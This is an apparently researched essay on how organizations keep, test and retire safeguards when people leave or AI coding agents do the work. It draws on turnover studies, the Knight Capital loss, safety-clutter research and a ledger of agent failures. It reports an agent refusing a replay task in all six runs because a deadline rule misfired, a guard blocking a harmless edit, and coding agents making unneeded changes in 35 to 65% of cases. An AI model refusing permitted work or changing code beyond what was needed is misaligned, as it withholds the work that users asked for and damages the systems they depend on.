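### Whether structure can replace people

Keeping people may not be the only remedy for turnover, because experiments suggest that the damage depends on how a group organizes its work. Rao and Argote (2006) reported that structure changed how much turnover hurt laboratory groups. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) describes a later experiment on one kind of structure, the pattern of communication.

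The researchers had 109 groups of four build a small program that filtered news, using an unfamiliar graphical tool. Members could communicate only by instant message. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in others all messages went through one central member, much as a software architect might coordinate a team. After a 30-minute practice task, the researchers replaced one member of some groups with a newcomer.

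| Estimated effect of replacing a member | Everyone connected | One central member |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program (average 2.0) | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Useful new features proposed (average 4.4) | −1.3 | +1.4 |

Turnover hurt the fully connected groups and helped the centralized ones, and the difference was statistically significant for both measures. Newcomers in centralized groups received a much larger share of the messages, which probably helped the group use what they could contribute. But network and turnover together explained only about 6% of the variation in errors. Among groups that kept all their members, the fully connected ones had a better shared sense of who knew what than the centralized ones.

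The newcomers in this experiment received the same training and specialized information as the people they replaced. Argote and colleagues therefore tested how well a group absorbs a newcomer, not whether it can recover a reason that only the departed member knew.

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, using 48 months of turnover data from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The link was pronounced at stores whose managers tolerated deviations from standard procedures, but it disappeared at stores whose managers enforced the procedures. This protection may have a limit. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a study of 30 divisions of one agency, found that for highly standardized tasks,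 performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell as turnover increased further.

The retail result arguably favors the second view over the fourth, since the stores did well without keeping people. But Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. Discipline will keep a store counting the till twice, but it is less useful when head office proposes to drop the second count, because people can't tell from a standard procedure whether it should change.

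### Overlap, apprenticeship and rehearsal

Naur compares learning a program's theory to learning a musical instrument. The newcomer has to do the work under the guidance of someone who already knows how, and discuss with them how the program relates to the world and where its limits are. This takes time when both people are present, but Flixborough's engineer left before a successor arrived.

Some firms routinely have new employees overlap with the people they replace. In *How Costly is Turnover?*, Kuhn and Yu (2019) studied 118 menswear stores in China whose employees had to give two weeks' notice. The company used the notice period to recruit, and new employees did much of their settling in while the departing colleague was still there. Only a quarter of departures left a store short of staff.

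A new worker may learn how a shop works in two weeks, but is unlikely to see a rare hazard in that time. If a dangerous situation comes up at random twice a year on average, a two-week overlap with their predecessor has about a 7% chance of including one, and a six-month overlap has about a 63% chance. For anything rarer, even a long apprenticeship may not be enough, and the predecessor has to stage the situation.

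In a simple rehearsal, the engineer who added the five-second wait could plant a fault in a copy of the payment service and ask the successor to find it, or ask what would happen if the processor's records ran a minute behind. This exercise tests the successor's understanding of the safeguard, while the fifth view's tests check whether the safeguard works.

Retelling accidents is cheaper and can reach people who never met the predecessor. Kletz's newsletters did this at ICI. Stories also fit the way people learn the reasons for a safeguard, often from a single incident. But the case for retelling and rehearsal rests mostly on experience and plausibility.

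### How people lose track while agents do the work

All of these practices assume that experienced people keep doing the work. Ginac (2026) argues in *Epistemological Debt* that AI tools undermine this assumption. Epistemological debt is the share of a system's behavior that no maintainer can currently explain. It differs from Storey's intent debt, which covers what a team has failed to write down, because a team can have it however good its documents are.

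The debt grows in two ways. People new to a system hand the work to an agent before they understand any of it, so they never form a theory of the system, which Ginac calls non-construction. The second way is divergence, where people who do understand the system stop working out changes themselves, so their knowledge stays the same while the system changes.

Ginac illustrates divergence with an invented case close to the five-second wait. An engineer built the retry logic of a payment service and knows it better than anyone. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework it. She reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. Then customers start seeing duplicate charges. She looks first at the check she designed, which refuses a second payment carrying the same key, and finds it working as intended. Her knowledge of the system is out of date, because one of the changes moved where the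 software creates the key. Each retry now arrives with a new key, so the check doesn't recognize it as a repeat.

To distinguish this from approving changes out of habit, Ginac proposes telling the reviewer to look again carefully. If the reviewer then finds the fault, the problem was inattention. If not, the reviewer's knowledge is missing or out of date, and asking for more careful reviews will not help.

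In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of the day, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. Those operators were at least still around while their successors trained. Coding agents make the problem worse because experts and newcomers stop doing the work at the same time, so a newcomer who sits beside an expert may watch someone else read an agent's output. Naur's remedies also become much less effective. Nobody on the original team ever had a theory of the generated change, and although an agent can easily write the program again, people then skip the work through which they would have come to understand it.

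Ginac offers a conceptual framework and did not run a study. Ginac cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI assistance understood it less well, which fits non-construction. There is no comparable measurement of divergence, the other half of the framework. The framework predicts that firms that rely more on AI will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures but no longer to notice them, which could be tested.

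Ginac also discusses an incident at Amazon in March 2026. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company then corrected the wiki. Ginac points out that correcting the wiki doesn't show whether anyone understood the system that failed. The public record doesn't show this either, so the incident is only a possible example of Ginac's concern.

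### Owners, practice and a limit on change

The fourth view implies first that firms using agents should give every vital safeguard a named human owner and have a successor in place before that owner leaves. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, summarize two roundtables of researchers and practitioners that point in this direction. They expect people to remain responsible for code that agents write, and they foresee agents holding the engineering knowledge while people hold the knowledge of the organization.

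But making someone responsible for a safeguard doesn't ensure that they understand it. A firm could test this by asking them to explain, without AI help, what would happen if the safeguard disappeared. Ginac suggests a similar test before any far-reaching change, in which the responsible maintainer describes what the change would do under a particular failure.

Owners also need to do some of the work. Under Ginac's proposal, anyone new to a system, however senior, would first work out and defend a change to it unaided, and could use generative tools on that part only afterward. People who already know the system would re-derive the most consequential changes themselves, such as any change to production data, instead of only reviewing them. Ginac admits that this slows delivery and that nobody has shown it works.

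The third measure is a limit on how much agents may change before a person can explain the system again. A simple calculation shows why such a limit can't cover everything. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts. Agents change 50 of them each week, chosen at random, and people have time to work through 10 changed parts. If u is the share that nobody can explain, it levels off when

50(1 − u) = 10

which gives u = 80%. If the firm set a limit of 5%, the agents would reach it in the second week, and after that they could change only about 10 more explained parts a week. Few firms would accept that. But if only 40 of the parts contain safeguards, agents will change about two of those a week, and people can keep up easily.

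These numbers are invented, and they leave out the problem in Ginac's example, where the damaging change was outside the check. The limit would have to cover everything each safeguard depends on, and a firm needs someone who understands the system to identify those dependencies.

### People leave, and keeping them costs money

People are also an unreliable store of knowledge. In the ambulance companies that David and Brachet studied, skills faded even among those who stayed. People with the right background can also be wrong, like the OpenSSL developer who answered Debian's maintainer. Relying on one expert therefore has the same weakness as relying on one test.

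Retention can also cost more than it seems to return. In the menswear stores, Kuhn and Yu estimated that a departure costs about 63 days of one employee's wages. Cutting turnover by a tenth would save only enough to fund a 0.6% raise, so raising wages to reduce turnover would almost certainly not pay for itself. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* describes a randomized trial in which a retail chain's chief executive asked some store managers to do what they could to reduce quitting. Quits fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and fell again after a reminder. Sales did not change, and the managers spent less time on customer service.

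Both studies measure what a shop loses in ordinary trading. They would miss the harm from losing the only person who knows why a check exists, since that loss may not affect sales for years. Their results are a good argument against trying to keep everyone, but the fourth view calls for keeping only a few people for each vital safeguard. A firm could partly do this by paying a former engineer for two days a month.

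### What agents change in Naur's argument

The more serious objection is that an agent can read a program's whole history faster than any newcomer could, which might make the people who understand the system unnecessary. This objection applies to some of Naur's premises more than others.

The use of agents gives no reason to doubt the first two. Programs still have to change, and agents that change them without the relevant knowledge do damage, as RepoClean showed.

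Naur may also be right that nobody can reduce this knowledge to rules, but that implies less about what computers can do than it did in 1985. Naur concluded that nothing that works by rules could have the knowledge, and at the time programmers mostly had to state the rules that computers followed. A language model learns similarities from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. It can therefore recognize that a new demand resembles an old one, though perhaps not as well as an experienced maintainer.

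The claim that newcomers must work alongside people who hold the theory looks doubtful for agents. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents built on sound earlier work with only the code to go on. But Naur's compiler decayed over ten years through changes that worked, and a sequence of three changes judged by tests could not have revealed that kind of decay.

Naur's claim that a dead program cannot be revived also looks doubtful. Parnas's student had already revived one, and Chakrabarti's experiment on real rule files suggests that a model can reconstruct useful reasons from a project's history. When agents fail at this, the reason is often more ordinary than the one Naur gave. In the migration by Alves and colleagues, the agent lost rules that it could have read in the old code. Better models may well make fewer such mistakes.

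An agent cannot learn by reading what nobody recorded, such as the lag that made the five-second wait necessary. It could rediscover that lag by experimenting with the real processor or by asking the company that runs it, but only if something prompted it to look. Knowledge that only people hold is probably a smaller part of a program than Naur believed, though it may include the reasons for many safeguards.

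An agent that works out such a reason may be able to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it, which is all Ryle's definition requires. But when the session ends, the agent loses that understanding except for what it has written down, so in Naur's terms the team dissolves after every session.

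## Fifth view: test safeguards and retire those no longer needed

The first four views are ways of keeping safeguards in place. Supporters of the fifth object that keeping every check a firm can't explain also does harm. Useless checks make the vital ones hard to pick out, and people who meet enough of them stop taking any check seriously. Supporters therefore want firms to test each safeguard from time to time and use the results to decide which still prevent something and which to remove. Management researchers would call the removal unlearning.

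Suppose the shop in the payment example has switched to a processor with instant records, so the five-second wait now only delays customers. If the service contains a dozen old safeguards and an engineer has deleted eleven without trouble, they probably won't look hard at the twelfth, which may still be needed.

### Clutter on building sites

Safety researchers call the useless part "safety clutter". Rae and colleagues introduced the term in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work itself safer. *Safety clutter* (2026), by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarizes the three mechanisms that Rae's group found to produce it. Firms duplicate activities that serve the same purpose. They apply rules too generally, such as making office staff follow protocols meant for high-risk field work. They also specify simple practices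 in so much detail that the practices become a burden.

Clutter builds up because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. Accidents and outside demands often prompt new tasks, but people rarely have occasion to ask which old ones could go. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes how corrective actions after serious accidents became blanket requirements that applied even where the risk was absent. One safety coordinator said an old policy "does not match what we actually do now".

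Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and a researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. They distinguish "pure" clutter, which has little value however people carry it out, from "conditional" clutter, a useful activity spoiled by its design or delivery. So if a twelve-page form contains one question that prevents falls, the firm should shorten the form and keep the question. Raheemy and colleagues warn that decluttering too broadly can weaken real protection.

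This research shows that experienced people regard much safety work as useless, but they could be wrong about some of it. A check against an accident that happens once in twenty years will seem useless to nearly everyone who performs it. Raheemy and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers need more evidence to show that clutter causes serious injuries. The argument that clutter hides the important controls is reasonable, but little evidence supports it so far.

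### Whether written rules always pile up

If organizations only added rules and never removed them, every old firm would eventually be unable to function. The best-known study of whether rules only accumulate is *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), by James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou. They used Stanford University's archives to trace its written rules from 1891 to 1987, including those on the student honor system, faculty appointments and purchasing.

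*Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (Vakkuri, 2002), a Finnish review of the book, reports that Stanford created more rules than it abolished. But the number of rules did not grow exponentially or simply follow the size of the university. Removing old rules made room for new ones. The more often Stanford had changed a rule, the more likely it was to change that rule again, so some rules came up for revision repeatedly while others got little attention.

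Schulz (1998) found that a large American research university produced new rules more slowly as its stock of rules grew. Schulz's explanation is that when rules cover most situations, people meet fewer situations they have to learn from. Rules can also decline in number. *Weber and legal rule evolution* found that a regional water law had fewer sections and less text after 90 years, during which it alternated between slow expansion and sudden collapse.

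For safeguards, how rules disappear may matter more than how many there are. Earlier studies found that, in some settings, the longer a rule went unchanged, the less likely the organization was to revise it and the more likely it was to suspend it altogether. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) reproduced this pattern with a simulation in which organizations tolerate outdated rules until the rules are beyond repair. Suppose a purchasing rule sets an obsolete price limit and requires a second signature that still prevents fraud. Suspending the rule instead of correcting the limit would also remove the signature requirement. Maintainers who rewrite an overgrown rule file wholesale risk losing useful safeguards in the same way.

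Regular revision is feasible, at least for ordinary rules. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* (Osadchiy, 2011) cites a study of a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules 655 times in 18 years, or roughly once per rule every seven years. These studies show how organizations retire rules but not how well they choose which ones to retire, because none examined whether the abolished rules were still needed.

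### Unused code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012, partly because it had left unused code in place for nine years. This account comes from a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the total. An old feature of SMARS called Power Peg used a counter to stop once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order was full, but this did no harm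 while nobody used it.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

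On August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers began to malfunction too, because they still had Power Peg and orders with the flag kept arriving.

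If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, this accident could not have happened. The SEC adds that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. Knight's staff also overlooked a live warning. Before the market opened, the firm's system sent them 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

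But Power Peg was an old feature that had lost its safeguard, not an obsolete safeguard. The accident began when Knight tried to retire the feature and removed it incompletely. Undoing the change made the accident worse because the earlier version of SMARS had been safe only as long as no order carried the flag.

Knight had also tested its safeguards, but testing existing safeguards doesn't reveal missing ones. Its 2011 compliance review listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

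### A ledger of 118 agent failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) is the most direct study of when to retire safeguards for AI agents. It covers six weeks of changes to one repository, a collection of text files and small programs in which the author keeps track of a job search, language study and personal deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited it daily under a shared set of rules. The author's policy was to log any agent mistake that could happen again and add a "lesson", either a written rule or a check in code.

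The resulting ledger contains 118 failures. Stale documentation was the largest group with 48, though 35 of those came from audits on a single day. Without that day, it accounts for 13 of 83. The author responded to 23 failures with a written rule and to 38 with code, and in the other 57 cases only corrected the document or record. The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the fixes, and after 8 it did not recur for at least a week. For the other 71, too little time had passed to tell or the records were inconclusive.

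Each check against stale documentation stopped the pattern it was written for, but a different kind of stale statement appeared within one to nine days. The system had no routine for removing old lessons, and its rule text tripled to about 15,000 words despite one thorough manual pruning.

Some lessons led to fixes that caused new problems. A guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit because its text quoted a forbidden command. A timer that kept copies of the repository in sync set aside and reapplied unsaved edits 197 times, and some of these operations caused conflicts while agents were working.

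A language model can help find candidates for retirement by looking for text that no longer matches the system. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this on a snapshot with 47 known stale statements and 20 planted errors, running the audit three times with each of three models. The best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found about half of the known stale statements per run and 64% over its three runs together. All nine runs missed the same 12. The real share found may be lower still, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47. At least 93% of what each run reported was correct, so the list from such an audit is reliable, though very incomplete.

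The audits were best at finding statements that contradicted another current file. Together, the nine runs found 30 of 37 such statements, but only 2 of the 5 that required reading the change history. This suggests that audits could also miss outdated reasons for safeguards. If a comment gives a slow processor as the reason for the five-second wait, and the processor has since become fast, nothing in the repository contradicts the comment.

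### Replaying old failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tried a more direct test, which recreates the situation before a safeguard existed and checks whether the agent still fails:

1. Choose a past failure for which both the original task and the fix are on record.
2. Make two isolated copies of the project as it stood just before the fix.
3. Add the fix, and nothing else, to one copy, and give both the same neutral label in the change history so that the agent can't tell them apart.
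4. Have an agent attempt the original task several times in each copy.
5. Compare how often the failure occurs.

If the agent fails only in the copy without the fix, the firm should keep the fix. If it fails in both copies, the fix doesn't work. If it fails in neither, the fix may be obsolete. The table gives the results for five past failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which attempted each task three times in each copy.

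| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts after adding a file of instructions | Check in code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined) |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Putting a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check in code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
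| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each, not counting the work of reconstructing the tasks. At that price, a firm could repeat the test whenever it changed models.

The replay properly tested only one of the three fixes, out of five, that look ready for retirement. In the cover-letter task, both copies still contained a written ban on the dash, so the ban may be why the agent never used it. In the task with the destructive command, no agent tried the command, so the replay did not test the block. In logs of ordinary work, the same guard stopped 13 of 19 commands that delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite shared history by force. Some of those commands may have been harmless, but an owner who had removed the guard after six clean replays would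 have lost that protection.

In the remaining test, of the rule about reversed decisions, the agent did face the original situation without the rule and got it right all three times. But an agent that makes the mistake half the time would still avoid it in three straight runs one time in eight. The original failures occurred with other models and tools, and a reconstructed task can miss whatever triggered the mistake. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls the results exploratory, and they come from one repository whose owner designed the rules, chose the failures and judged the outcomes.

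The fifth task failed to test its safeguard because another safeguard blocked it. This was a rule in the repository that required agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The copies contained old deadlines that looked imminent by the computer's clock, so the agent refused the task in all six runs.

Runs with other models suggest that a retired safeguard may become necessary again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. The check caught one of the two letters, and the other went through in a copy without the check. A firm that dropped the check after upgrading and later moved some work to an older, cheaper model could see the problem return. The written rule about time estimates seemed to have no effect on Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the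 rule and two of three without it.

### Why clean runs say little about rare hazards

Replay suits mistakes that an agent makes often. If a mistake occurs in half of all runs, ten clean runs in a row would be a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. But suppose a hazard appears once in 1,000 runs when the safeguard is missing. The chance that 30 runs without the safeguard all turn out clean is

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97

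Even if the safeguard is still needed because the hazard appears once in 1,000 runs, a maintainer should see 30 clean runs about 97% of the time. Someone who started out 50% sure that the hazard was gone, and otherwise expected it at that rate, should be only about 51% sure after 30 clean runs.

More runs would help, up to a point. If the hazard were still present, the chance of about 3,000 clean runs in a row would be 5%, and at 12 cents a run the test would cost about $350. The same assurance for a hazard that appears once in a million runs would cost about $350,000. Money may not be the main obstacle, because repeating one task in one copy samples only the agent's behavior. If the simulated processor in that copy always makes records available instantly, the five-second wait will look useless after any number of runs.

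A better approach is to create the dangerous situation on purpose, as the second view's test for double charges does. This takes only a few runs, but someone has to know which conditions to recreate. For rare hazards, the fifth view therefore depends on the first, and the most useful thing to record with a new safeguard may be a way to reproduce the failure that led to it.

A staged test also can't show whether the real processor's records still lag. It shows only that the wait would prevent double charges if they did. A firm could pass the test every month for ten years even though the lag ended in the first year. To find out whether the danger still exists, the firm has to observe the real processor.

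### Retiring a safeguard so that it can come back

No test can settle every case, so a firm should retire safeguards in a way that limits the damage if retiring one proves to be a mistake. The simplest measure is to set a date for review, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each lesson necessary and when to test it again. The firm could let a formatting rule lapse on that date. If a safeguard protects against serious harm, the firm should test it on that date and keep it running until someone has looked at the result. Otherwise, the safeguard could lapse because someone missed a reminder.

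Before removing a safeguard, the firm can often measure what removal would do. The payment service could check the processor's records immediately after a lost reply, log the result, then wait five seconds and check again as it does now. It would act only on the second check. Whenever the first check found nothing and the second found a charge, the wait had prevented a double payment. If the wait still prevents three a week, the log should contain about twelve such cases after four weeks, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 100,000. A trial removal for 1% of payments would reveal far less in that time, and it could make a customer pay twice. Not every safeguard can be measured this way, but many checks can run for a while in a mode that records what they would have blocked.

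The next stage is to disable the safeguard without deleting it. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee, 2026) proposes such a scheme for the memory of business agents. Active knowledge is available for normal use, dormant knowledge is out of use but recoverable, and an agent can't restore retired knowledge on its own. In the paper's example, risk limits that suit a calm market go dormant in a crisis and return when the market calms down.

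Software gives each item a relevance score that rises with its usefulness and reliability and falls with its age and the harm it does. To avoid reacting to a single bad week, it uses a running average:

S(t) = aS(t − 1) + (1 − a)r(t)

Here r(t) is the latest score, S(t) is the average, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average moves. An item goes dormant when its average stays below a low threshold for several reviews in a row. It becomes active again only if its average stays above a higher threshold and it proves useful in a trial that doesn't affect real decisions. The gap between the thresholds keeps items from switching back and forth. Permanent retirement requires approval by an owner or under a policy, and a ledger records every change of status and the evidence for it.

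Yash and colleagues report no experiments, and their score can undervalue safeguards. A rule against a rare disaster does nothing visible between disasters, so its measured usefulness may be close to zero for years. The risk of losing such a rule is greater in systems that forget automatically. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory that discards items partly according to how recently and how often the agent used them. In its simplest form, the chance of retaining an item after time t without use is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of decay. If that chance halves every 30 days, a rule that the agent needs once a year has about a 0.02% chance of remaining in memory until it is needed.

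Gu and colleagues tested their system on records from a telephone company's marketing and service assistant. It kept more than 70% of the high-value content. Losing the rest may be acceptable for customers' preferences, but losing up to three in ten safeguards would not be. The decay rate can vary by type of memory, so a firm could set it to zero for safeguards if someone has labeled them.

Knight Capital shows the risk of disabling a feature but leaving it in the running system. Power Peg went unused for nine years, but a live order could still start it after the rest of the system had changed. A disabled safeguard or feature should therefore have a date by which the firm either restores it or removes it from the running system. The firm can keep the old code in an archive that live software can't reach, along with the reason it was written, the test that reproduces the original failure,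 and the evidence that led to its retirement. Anyone who wants to bring it back should run that test again first, because the system around it will have changed, as SMARS had when Knight moved the counter.

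## Where the views disagree, and what evidence would decide

A firm with enough time and money could act on all five views by recording the reason for a check, enforcing the check in code, requiring approval to remove it, keeping someone on staff who understands it, and testing it every year. The views conflict when the firm lacks the time or money to do all of this, or when the reason for the check is already lost. People disagree most about what to do with a safeguard nobody can explain, whether findings about firms apply to agents, and whether better models will make these protections unnecessary.

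### A safeguard nobody can explain

Supporters of required approval would keep such a safeguard, while supporters of regular retirement worry about clutter. Each side is right about some safeguards, and a short calculation helps show which ones.

Let C be the yearly cost of keeping the safeguard and L the loss it would prevent. Let p be the chance, in any one year, that the firm needs it, meaning that the danger arises and nothing else would stop it. Keeping the safeguard costs C a year, and removing it costs pL a year on average. The firm should therefore remove it only if

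pL < C, or equivalently p < C/L

If a check costs $2,000 a year and would prevent a $5 million loss, the threshold is an annual probability of 2,000/5,000,000, or 0.04%. The firm should keep the check if it expects to need it at least once in 2,500 years. If the same check would prevent only a $10,000 loss, the threshold is 20%, and the firm can remove it if it expects to need it less than once every five years. Part of the dispute disappears once both sides say whether they mean safeguards against large losses or small ones.

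C should include the cost of clutter. If an unexplained check distracts people and so costs twice its budget, the threshold in the first case rises only to 0.08%. For large losses, clutter changes the answer only if it makes people miss another danger of similar size.

Nobody knows p exactly, and being fairly sure that a check is useless often doesn't justify removing it. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the danger has gone, and thinks that, if it hasn't, it would arise once in 100 years. The average chance is then 0.1% a year, two and a half times the threshold. Removing the check would save $2,000 a year but cost $5,000 a year on average. The engineer would need to be more than 96% sure for removal to make sense.

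Years without an accident rarely provide that much confidence. Even after removing the check, a firm would need about 7,500 such years to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of an accident was below 0.04%. Many firms with the same equipment could pool their records, but a single firm has to rely on understanding the danger.

Doubt also makes an investigation worth paying for. A $3,000 investigation that settled whether the danger still exists would have a 90% chance of letting the engineer remove the check, which would save $2,000 a year. The expected saving is $1,800 a year, so the investigation pays for itself in about 20 months. The firm should keep the check until the investigation is finished.

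### Ruin, and many removals at once

The formula treats a small chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $2,000. That is reasonable for a large company but not for one with $3 million in reserves, which the loss would bankrupt. If its owners consider bankruptcy as bad as losing $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%. When lives are at risk, many people would reject the trade altogether or limit the risk regardless of the savings.

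It also matters whether the firm would notice a mistake in time to correct it, because being able to restore a safeguard helps little if the first sign of trouble is the full loss. The shop in the payment example could refund a few double charges and restore the five-second wait, but Debian's weak keys stayed in use for 20 months.

Reviewing a whole system in one day creates another difficulty for an agent, because safeguards often back each other up. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of arising each year, and each of two independent checks misses it 2% of the time. Removing either check adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of harm, which is below the threshold. Removing the second then adds almost a full percentage point, about 25 times the threshold. An agent that judges each check against the system as it was before any removals would remove both, saving $4,000 a year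 but adding about $50,000 a year in expected losses. It should recalculate after every removal or judge the whole batch together.

The agent's estimates may also all be wrong in the same way. Suppose it removes 1,000 checks, estimating a 0.03% chance per year that the firm will need each one. If the estimates are right, the firm saves $2 million a year and loses an average of $1.5 million. If every estimate is ten times too low, the average loss is $15 million a year. If a hundred engineers judged ten checks each, their errors would probably partly cancel out.

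### How often unexplained checks still matter

Agents sometimes change things they should leave alone and sometimes fail to make changes that are needed, and an instruction that reduces the first mistake can cause the second. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that developers had already fixed, so no change was needed. Five recent models made undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the problem first helped, but it also led them to leave partly fixed bugs alone when the code still needed repair. A rule that requires proof before anyone removes a check could likewise leave a firm with more useless checks.

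Agents also have trouble noticing that a rule no longer applies. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), agents had to keep an up-to-date account of a changing business system's rules. None of the three models tested dropped a rule that the system had stopped applying. All three had changed the fields that used to trigger the rule and seen nothing happen. One did this eight times, and 35 times it read a list of active rules that did not include the old one. A new effect gave the agents something to explain, but the absence of an expected effect did not, because nothing in their harness compared what happened with what they had predicted. A harness could make that comparison, so this weakness is probably fixable.

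Researchers would need to know what share of unexplained safeguards guard against a danger that still exists to settle what to do with them, and no study described here has measured that share. They could estimate it by drawing a few hundred safeguards at random from many firms and investigating each safeguard thoroughly, using old records, former employees and staged tests. In the example above, where such a danger would arise once in 100 years, the break-even share is 4%, so firms could usually retire unexplained safeguards if the share turned out to be 1% and should usually keep them if it was 10%.

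### A new session compared with a new employee

The case for keeping people who understand a system and the estimates of how much turnover costs both rest mostly on evidence from firms. How much of that evidence applies to AI agents depends on several comparisons, each of which needs its own test.

A new session resembles a new employee because neither remembers the work that came before. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this comparison with teams of agents that build software together. When a problem keeps recurring, some agents propose a rule and others approve it. For example, nobody may merge a changed interface until a reviewer has checked it against the written specification and current tests. Software then applies the rule to whichever agent holds the relevant role, by assigning the review and blocking changes that lack the required evidence.

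Du and colleagues then gave the rules to new agents that had no memory of the earlier work and a different product to build.

| What the new agents inherited | Share of behavioral tests passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same text, also applied by software | 41.2% |

Agent teams, like the shops that Ton and Huckman studied, did better when working rules outlasted the people or agents who made them. Applying the rules in software added 6.5 percentage points to the effect of providing them as text, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 15.6, so the true advantage could be small. In a separate experiment, teams that developed their own rules met 22.2% of their groups of requirements when software applied the rules and 15.0% when the rules were only text.

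This supports the second view, but it doesn't show whether newcomers would protect a rule they didn't understand, because the new agents could not change or retire what they inherited. A human newcomer who finds a rule pointless can campaign against it. Du and colleagues leave gradual turnover and deliberate forgetting for later research, and the reason for a rule would matter most under those conditions.

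The comparison also fails for general skill. A replacement paramedic may be less skilled than the one who left, which David and Brachet had to allow for, but a new session of the same model has exactly the same general skill as the last one. It lacks only the local knowledge that wasn't saved. Results about lost skill therefore apply poorly to agents, while results about lost local knowledge may apply more strongly.

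### Compaction compared with a hurried handover

An employee with an hour left at a firm will describe the unfinished work and forget to mention rules that nobody has recently broken. Compaction produces similar gaps, as Chen found when summaries left out company policies. But a harness can save the full session for the agent to search later, while the firm loses access to a departing employee's memory. A firm can also test a summarizer on a thousand old sessions before relying on it, which it can't do with an employee's handover.

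A successor who has the notes must still notice which ones are out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STALE* with 400 invented conversation histories. In one, a user says they cycle to work, and months later mentions a broken leg without referring to cycling. An assistant planning the user's commute should realize that the injury matters. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

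The phrasing of the question made a large difference. When the two messages concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, and the question asked directly whether the old information still held, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time. When the question took the old information for granted, it was right only 30% of the time. A manager who writes "since this delay is left over from debugging, please remove it" is also taking an assumption for granted. The agent might have recognized the delay's purpose if the manager had asked about it neutrally.

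The main difficulty was recognizing that new information made old information outdated. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, retrieved the new evidence about 78% of the time on questions that mentioned the old information. But when new evidence first arrived and LightMem found the old entry it contradicted, it marked that entry for updating in only 3.3% of cases. A prototype that decides what each new message invalidates as soon as the message arrives raised a small model's score from 8.7% to 68%. The models are several months old and the tests covered everyday topics, so the scores don't predict how a current agent would treat a payment check.

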